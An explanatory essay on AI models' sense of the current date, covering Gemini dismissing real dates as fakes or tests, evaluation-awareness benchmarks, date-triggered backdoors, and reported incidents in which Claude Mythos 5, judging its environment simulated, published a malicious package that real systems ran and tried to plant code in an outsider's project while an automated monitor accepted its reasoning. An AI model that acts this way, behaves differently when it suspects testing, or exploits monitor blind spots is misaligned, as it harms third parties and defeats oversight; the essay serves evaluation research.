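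Language models sometimes give precise but wrong dates. In June 2025, tanaikech asked Google's Gemini for the date in several ways (*Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling*, 2025). The Gemini app gave the right date, which its reply attributed to information supplied with the request. The answers were wrong through the API and Google's AI Studio, which did not supply a date. On June 6, 2025, one reply gave the date as July 28, 2024 and another as October 28, 2023, both with a time to the second. The nine-month gap between these answers is good evidence that the model was making them up.

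How much the model should say about its uncertainty depends on the task. If someone asks how old a person born in May 1990 is, the model can answer "about 37, if it's 2027". If someone asks whether they have missed a legal deadline, the model should ask for the date first. A model that can run code or search the web can usually look up the date, and should do so before relying on an estimate. When searching for current tax rules, it can also leave out the year to avoid searching for the wrong one.

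### When the developer supplies the date

When the developer supplies the current date, the model normally uses it instead of its own estimate. Like the earlier prompt for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model the current date and its reliable knowledge cutoff, which for Fable 5.1 is the end of June 2026.

The rest of the instructions deal with the gap between the two dates. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should name the last person it knows of, warn that this may be out of date and suggest a web search. If a user mentions an event that may have happened after the cutoff, Claude should neither confirm nor deny the event unless it can search. It should mention its cutoff only when relevant.

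A model that knows both its training cutoff and the current date can work out more than these rules require. The final of the 2026 men's football World Cup was scheduled for July 19, three weeks after Claude's cutoff. If the app gives the date as October 1, 2026, Claude can be almost certain that a team has won the tournament, though it can't know which one. When a user says that a particular team won, "neither confirm nor deny" is a reasonable policy, but Claude should also say that the claim is plausible.

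Anthropic also warns Claude that users can switch models mid-conversation, so an earlier message giving a different cutoff may be correct for the model that wrote it. Without this warning, a model could mistake another model's cutoff for its own.

Google is blunter in *プロンプト設計戦略* ("Prompt design strategies"), which advises programmers to tell Gemini 3 Flash that it "MUST follow the provided current time" when it writes search queries. The same instruction ends "Remember it is 2026 this year", and a separate line gives the model its cutoff, January 2025. An earlier version of the advice had "2025" in place of "2026". A programmer who copied that version and never updated it would have been giving the model the wrong year since January 2026, possibly alongside a correct date from the computer's clock.

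### When to doubt a stated date

A stated date earlier than the end of the training data must be wrong. If a model remembers an election in November 2026 and its prompt gives today's date as May 3, 2026, the prompt probably contains an old date. The model should first check that it remembers the result and not just plans for the election. A date only a few days after the cutoff is possible but unlikely, because developers need time to finish a model. It is more plausible during testing than in a released product.

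The date a model is given can also become outdated during a conversation. Anthropic says its apps supply the date at the start of every conversation, but a user may return to the same conversation three weeks later. The supplied date is then only the earliest possible date for the later messages.

It also matters who supplied the date and whether they had a reason to lie. Users can type text that looks like an official notice, and Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about such text when it pushes Claude to act against its values. Anthropic also allows Claude to reproduce song lyrics first published before 1929, but Claude must rely on what it knows of the song's date and not on "the person's say-so". A user who wants the lyrics has a motive to misdate the song. Very few people have a motive to lie about today's date, though someone might claim it is 2095 to argue that a song's copyright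 has expired.

A model should not distrust a date just because it is late. If its cutoff is June 2026 and a system prompt gives the date as November 2028, it should accept that date without comment. November 2028 is near the end of the range in the worked example, but a computer's clock is far more reliable than an estimate that is uncertain by two years.

### Gemini 3 rejects the year 2025

Gemini models could reject a correct date well before Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user found that the model's reasoning described some 2025 dates in a script's output as "far in the future". After the user told the model that the date was April 3, 2025, its reasoning included the possibilities that the user had made a typo, was mistaken, was testing it or had a computer with the wrong date, but not that its own date was wrong. The model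 replied that according to its "internal system clock" it was April 3, 2024.

No such clock exists, and the model had apparently taken the day and month from the user's message and changed the year. Its training data ran to January 2025, nine months past the date it kept giving. Another user in the thread described troubleshooting a Windows network with a model that repeatedly flagged the system date as wrong, and losing time before realising that the model had the date wrong.

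The best-known case came seven months later, on November 17, 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, tried Gemini 3 the day before its release. BusinessGhana reports that the model treated the year as still 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it when he gave the real date. He showed it news articles, images and search results. By his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, it replied that he had made them with generative AI, called real Wikipedia entries fake, listed the "dead giveaways", and cited tiny details in image thumbnails as proof.

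Karpathy then realised that he had not turned on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the news and reversed its answer. It wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for "gaslighting" him. It also confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including a delay to the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and reported "a massive case of temporal shock". BusinessGhana points out that such phrases are not evidence that a language model feels shock.

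The model also expressed surprise that the Philadelphia Eagles had beaten the Kansas City Chiefs in the Super Bowl of February 2025. This fits training data that ended in January 2025, the date Google gives for Gemini 3 Flash, and suggests that Gemini 3 had data from the very start of 2025, even though it denied that it was 2025.

Searching did not always solve the problem. A programmer quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* found that Gemini often doubted that it was November 2025 while helping with code, and sometimes doubted its own search results. Gemini 3 Pro was still doing this in February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, it correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had suspected that the news reports were satire or came from an alternate reality. It treated the real models GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation about the future.

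In another case, the prompt gave the correct date, February 12, 2026. Gemini treated this as further evidence that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. When asked for the most surprising events of the year so far, it considered that the system clock might be wrong, or that it was meant to make predictions. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer after devoting much of its reasoning to whether the question was real.

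### Why more evidence did not help

Bayes' rule offers a simple account of this behaviour. The model initially gave 2025 so little probability that even good evidence could not raise it far enough. Suppose it considers only three possibilities and then sees a set of detailed, consistent articles from 2025. The figures are invented. The likelihood is the chance that a user would show the model such articles if that possibility were true.

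| Possibility | Narrow prior | Wide prior | Likelihood | Narrow prior, updated | Wide prior, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 2024 and nobody is pretending | 98.999% | 5% | 0.000001 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| It is 2024 and the articles are fake | 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| It is 2025 | 0.001% | 94% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

Both versions of the model receive the same articles and evaluate them in the same way. The version with the wide prior concludes that the year is 2025, while the version with the narrow prior assigns a probability close to 1 to somebody faking the articles. Under the narrow prior, the articles rule out an ordinary conversation in 2024, but most of that probability moves to faked articles and very little to 2025.

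Showing the model more articles of the same kind barely helps, because someone who could fake three could probably fake ten. Evidence that the user could not have produced helps much more. If a user faking the articles had a one in 10,000 chance of making Google's search results agree with them, finding that the results do agree raises the probability that the year is 2025 from 0.5% to 98%, even with the narrow prior. This fits what happened when Karpathy turned on the search tool.

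It may also explain why searching failed in the later cases. If the model treats its whole environment, including the search tool, as a possible test, then the search results should agree with the articles whether or not the articles are real. The results therefore no longer favour 2025, and the probability of 2025 stays at 0.5%.

The narrow prior was a mistake even without the articles. If Gemini 3 had wrongly placed its cutoff at the end of June 2024, the ranges in the worked example would have given 2024 a probability of only 3%, and 2025 47%. With its actual cutoff, January 2025, the probability of 2024 is zero. Either estimate would have led the model to expect a date in 2025 or later, so Karpathy's date would have been unsurprising.

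This is a model of the error, not a measurement of what happened inside Gemini. Nobody asked Gemini for probabilities before showing it the evidence.

### Other explanations

Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version with "a stale system prompt", meaning one with an old date. If so, the model's resistance was somewhat reasonable, since the developer had given it one date and a stranger another. But an old date can't explain the February cases, in which the prompt had the right date.

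Gemini 3 may also have a general tendency to favor its training data over its prompt. In its *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, Google Cloud warns that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by claiming that crabs have never existed, the model "may revert to its training data". If a model assumes it is 2024, a news report from 2025 seems to contradict the facts in much the same way. This tendency would explain the disbelief well, but it fits less well with the final answers in February, which mostly followed the search results the model had doubted.

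Some users wondered whether Google had trained the model to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document. Such attacks often depend on misleading a model about its situation, so training against them could make it treat surprising web pages as suspect. It would be less likely to treat a date supplied by the developer that way. Gemini 3 may instead have gone through so many artificial tasks in training that it learned to treat anything odd as a sign of another one. Its frequent references to tests support this, although a model could also mention a test just because that is one way to explain an impossible date.

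The simplest explanation is that nobody taught the model to expect a gap between its training data and the present. A model's stated year comes largely from the years in its fine-tuning examples, so if most of those contained 2024 dates, Gemini 3 would have learned to treat 2024 as the present. One user proposed teaching models that their knowledge will eventually be months out of date and the news will look strange. Anthropic does roughly this in Claude's prompt.

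These explanations are compatible, and the people who offered them could not see how Google had trained the model. The best supported is the lack of any expected gap between the training data and the present, because it accounts for Gemini 2.5, Karpathy's case and the February reports. It does not explain how elaborate the suspicions became, so an expectation of being tested probably also contributed.

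### Whether later models still do it

There is little public evidence about later models. Google's advice to remind Gemini 3 Flash that it is 2026 suggests that the company had seen at least a milder form of the problem in that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at greater risk than Gemini 3 Pro because Google released it three months later with the same January 2025 cutoff. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.6 Flash lists hallucinations and slowness among the known limitations, but not disbelief about the date. This omission is only weak evidence that the model lacks the problem, because the card refers readers to an earlier card for more limitations, and a user complained that Google had not listed the problem for Gemini 3 either.

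Other developers also seem to expect some disbelief. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic told Claude Opus 5 that two models had been suspended after Claude's cutoff, and added that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". This shows that Anthropic thought Claude might deny it, but isn't evidence that Claude had done so.

Recent training cutoffs could hide the problem for a while. If a model has data up to the spring or summer of 2026 and assumes the year is 2026, it will be right until the end of December. Even if its prior were as narrow as Gemini 3's, users wouldn't notice until 2027.

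A developer could find out early whether a model dismisses dates after its training cutoff. They could give the model prompts dated one, two and three years after the cutoff, with plausible news from each year, and count how often its reasoning treats the date as an error, a fiction or a test. The prompts should also include some absurd reports, because a model that accepts every report would otherwise get a perfect score.

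## What a sense of the date adds to situational awareness

If a model sees a news story from after its training cutoff, it has evidence about today's date and also that it is probably being tested or used, not trained. Drawing that second conclusion takes situational awareness, which *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines as knowing facts about oneself, being able to make inferences about one's situation, and acting on them. For example, a model could know when its training data end, infer that the present is probably a year or so later, and search the web before saying who is prime minister.

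### From a news story to the model's situation

Written out in full, the inference goes like this:

1. This text describes an event from after the model's training data end.
2. No training text can describe such an event.
3. So the model is not processing this text in training.
4. A model processes text only when someone is training, testing or using it.
5. So someone is testing or using the model.

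The conclusions follow, but the first two steps are less secure than they look.

Step 1 depends on the model having the right cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, put its own cutoff in 2021, years too early. If it relied on that answer, it would conclude that a news story from 2023 came after its training data, even though that data probably contained many stories from that year. The event also has to be real. A forecast, a novel or a tester's invented news report can carry any date, as the Polish comic story from 1905 does with its 1953 setting. And an event the model doesn't recognise may be an old one that it never learned about.

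The problem with step 2 is that the training data are incomplete until training ends. The year implied by OLMo 2's verb tenses moved forward by two years during its second stage of pre-training. At the start of that stage, some of the training text still to come was later than almost anything the model had learned. Fine-tuning examples can be newer still, and their dates can be invented. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples with shifted years, some of the dates were decades in the future. A model that took a future date as proof that it had been released would have been wrong throughout that experiment.

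A recent story can therefore only change the probability of each situation. In this invented example, a model starts with no information about which of the three situations it is in, and is then given a genuine story from six months after its training data end. The likelihood for each situation is the share of its prompts that contain such a story.

| Situation | Before the story | Likelihood if few tests use recent news | After | Likelihood if many tests do | After |
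|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 33% | 0.001 | 1% | 0.001 | under 1% |
| Test | 33% | 0.01 | 9% | 0.1 | 50% |
| Use | 33% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 | 50% |

The story nearly rules out training in both cases. Whether it also helps a model tell tests from real use depends on how often testers include news from after the cutoff, which the model can't observe. Some tests, such as LLMLagBench, include it on purpose.

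The absence of recent news is much weaker evidence, because most people who ask for help with a poem or a spreadsheet don't mention the news.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset and later tests

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) measures what models know about themselves and their circumstances, using more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. In one question, the model must choose which plan for persuading somebody it could carry out, writing thoughtful replies or relying on its charm and beauty. In other tasks, it must recognise its own writing. In the tasks closest to the inference above, the model reads a text and must judge what stage the model itself is at, for example whether its answer would probably count towards an evaluation of its abilities.

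All 16 models that Laine and colleagues tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Those results are now mainly of historical interest. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the stage questions for 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the models with 36 people. The median model beat the human groups at only one of 13 abilities, judging the stage.

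That comparison is less striking than it sounds. The people answered 153 questions, about a dozen for each ability. High-school students and engineers have little reason to know what a model's training text looks like. The questions also don't test a sense of the date separately. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes work by Needham and colleagues on what makes a situation look like a test. The signs included the vocabulary of evaluations, a tool for submitting answers and an unusually formal conversation, all of which a model can recognize without a sense of time.

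Newer models are good at combining such signs. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen case of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models were also well above chance.

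A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore separates *prompted* awareness, which a model shows when asked, from *unprompted* awareness, which appears in its own reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 simulated hacking exercises that tested whether it would stay within its instructions. The model mentioned that this might be their purpose in only 2% of runs, but identified it in 45% of its answers when the researchers asked afterwards.

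### Headlines from before and after the cutoff

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used news headlines from before and after models' training cutoffs to test whether the models could tell past events from future ones. Besides prompting the models, they trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes distinguished past from future events with about 90% accuracy.

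This is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Headlines from the same few months share names and subjects, so a probe could learn that a certain war or election belongs in the "future" group without detecting any representation of the model's own cutoff. Testing the probe on subjects missing from its training headlines would help show which explanation is right.

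A model with 90% accuracy would also be wrong about most of the texts it flags as later than its cutoff if such texts are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 texts it reads come from after the cutoff, and that it classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will flag 4.5 of the later texts and 9.5 of the earlier ones, so only 32% of the flagged texts are actually later. A long document or several independent stories would give a more reliable answer than a single headline.

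Price and colleagues also found that a model can be trained to behave differently when the news in its prompt seems to come from after its training cutoff. Ordinary safety training was effective at removing this behavior from the fairly small models they tested.

### When a date gives a test away

Simulated environments often handle time badly. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put AI agents in charge of a simulated crew's life support. At first, the sensor timestamps counted up from zero, which helped the agents infer that they were in a simulation. The researchers switched to realistic calendar dates and fixed other giveaways, such as placeholder sensor names. The agents then stopped describing their surroundings as a simulation in their reports. Because the researchers made several changes, this result doesn't show how much the dates contributed.

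*Trilemma* (2026) reports that agents noticed the clock advancing with each tool call. A clock that moves only when the agent acts is good evidence of a simulation, but weaker evidence that somebody invented the people and the problem as a test. *Trilemma* counts these two suspicions separately.

Conflicting dates can also reveal a test. Suppose testers set a simulated shop in August 2026 so they can reuse the test on later models, but the developer's own system gives the model a date in September 2025. The model then has good reason to doubt that the shop exists.

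Claude Mythos 5 took the correct year as evidence that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the clocks showed the year 2026.

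The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues safely recreated the situation and asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. In 12% of its answers, it cited the 2026 date as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this reasoning invalid because Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

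In another 1% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that separate websites all agreed on the date, as they would in a well-made simulation. Websites on the real internet would agree even more reliably, so the agreement is slight evidence against a simulation. Mythos 5 was attacking people's computers at the time, whereas Gemini 3, which had also taken a correct date for part of a test, was answering questions.

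The date was probably not the real reason for Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief about the environment. In a later assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said, and concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs only three times, after about 1% of its actions.

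A second model, which Anthropic was using for internal research, tested whether its internet was real. At one point it raised the possibility that June 2026 was not the real date, and that it might be in a sealed, "future-dated" copy of the world. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from the same point.

### The case for teaching temporal position

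A model that expects the present to be later than its training data has no reason to find a 2026 date suspicious in 2026. In its first report, Anthropic called situational awareness one factor that lets a model make aligned decisions, meaning those in line with its developers' intentions, and said that Claude's situational awareness had been wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues give a more everyday reason for a model to have a sense of the date, which is that many facts depend on the time.

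For situational awareness, a model should know the date and have a realistic amount of doubt about it. It should neither insist on its cutoff year nor treat every later date as a trick, and it should change its mind when it gets real evidence. For example, in a notice to Claude Opus 5 about two suspended models, quoted by Willison, Anthropic also tells Claude to check for newer information when it can search.

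The best objection also comes from the Mythos 5 incidents, in which the date was only one of many bad arguments. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer, 90% of the answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. Even if Anthropic had corrected the mistake about 2026, Mythos 5 would still have had many other excuses.

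Better evidence did not reliably change the model's behaviour either. Anthropic reran the episode from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without them. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet, and even then, in 22% of runs, it searched for a simulated place to publish it.

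So a correct sense of the date would probably not have prevented the attack. It would still have removed one excuse, and it might have made the others easier for someone else to catch. Anthropic found that an automated language-model monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor with the correct year, 2026, could at least have rejected the part of that reasoning based on the date.

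### The case for caution

The main worry is that a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well only in the test. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks* (2025) says that better situational awareness could make a model more capable in general, but that a model that can identify its training status could give the approved answers during testing and act differently after release. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, discusses the problem in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

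Situational awareness already makes test results hard to interpret. In simulated exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

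Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of the others. But in one task, a model reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and poured. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may also take more risks because nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a test would then overestimate bad behaviour, whereas it would underestimate bad behaviour if the model recognised it as an alignment test. A date that looks suspicious to the model could lead to either error.

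Arguably, a sense of the date adds little to what models can already detect. The signs of testing that Needham and colleagues identified are unrelated to dates, and some are hard to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* acknowledges that the task itself may reveal that it is a test, since many of the dangers testers study arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. Keeping a model confused about the year would make it less accurate for every user and leave most of these signs in place.

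Suppose the prompt in a 2024 test gives the date as May 6, 2024, but the model's training data run to June 2026. A model with a good sense of time will know that the date is wrong and may doubt the rest of the prompt. Testers can update the date, but to compare new results fairly with old ones, they have to check that the change hasn't altered the test's difficulty.

The second worry is that a model could behave differently depending on what it takes the date to be. Van Adrichem and colleagues list this as a possible harm, since someone could trigger hidden behaviour by manipulating the year. The bird-name experiment suggests that a model can also accidentally learn to link a period with a way of behaving. A model needs only a rough sense of the date for this, and Price and colleagues found that models from 2024 already had one, so leaving the subject out of training would not remove it.

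A developer can check whether a model's behavior depends on the date by giving it the same tasks with different dates and comparing what it does. Changing only the date in the prompt may not be enough, because this changed the year that OLMo 2 1B stated but rarely its tenses. Behavior tied to some other sign of the date might not change either. The test should therefore also include real news from after the cutoff, which testers can get by repeating the test some months after release.

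Li and colleagues advise against training models specifically to be more aware. They are mainly concerned with self-monitoring and a lasting self-image, and teaching a model that its information is probably a year old would add little to either. Which lesson the developer teaches matters more. It is true in most real use that the present is probably well after the model's data ends, and knowing this helps with ages, deadlines and searches. But a model taught that news from after its cutoff means it has been released would be wrong whenever testers use recent news, and the lesson would encourage it to treat tests and real use differently. A developer could teach the first lesson without the second by using late dates and fresh news in training and tests too, so that neither reliably indicates release.
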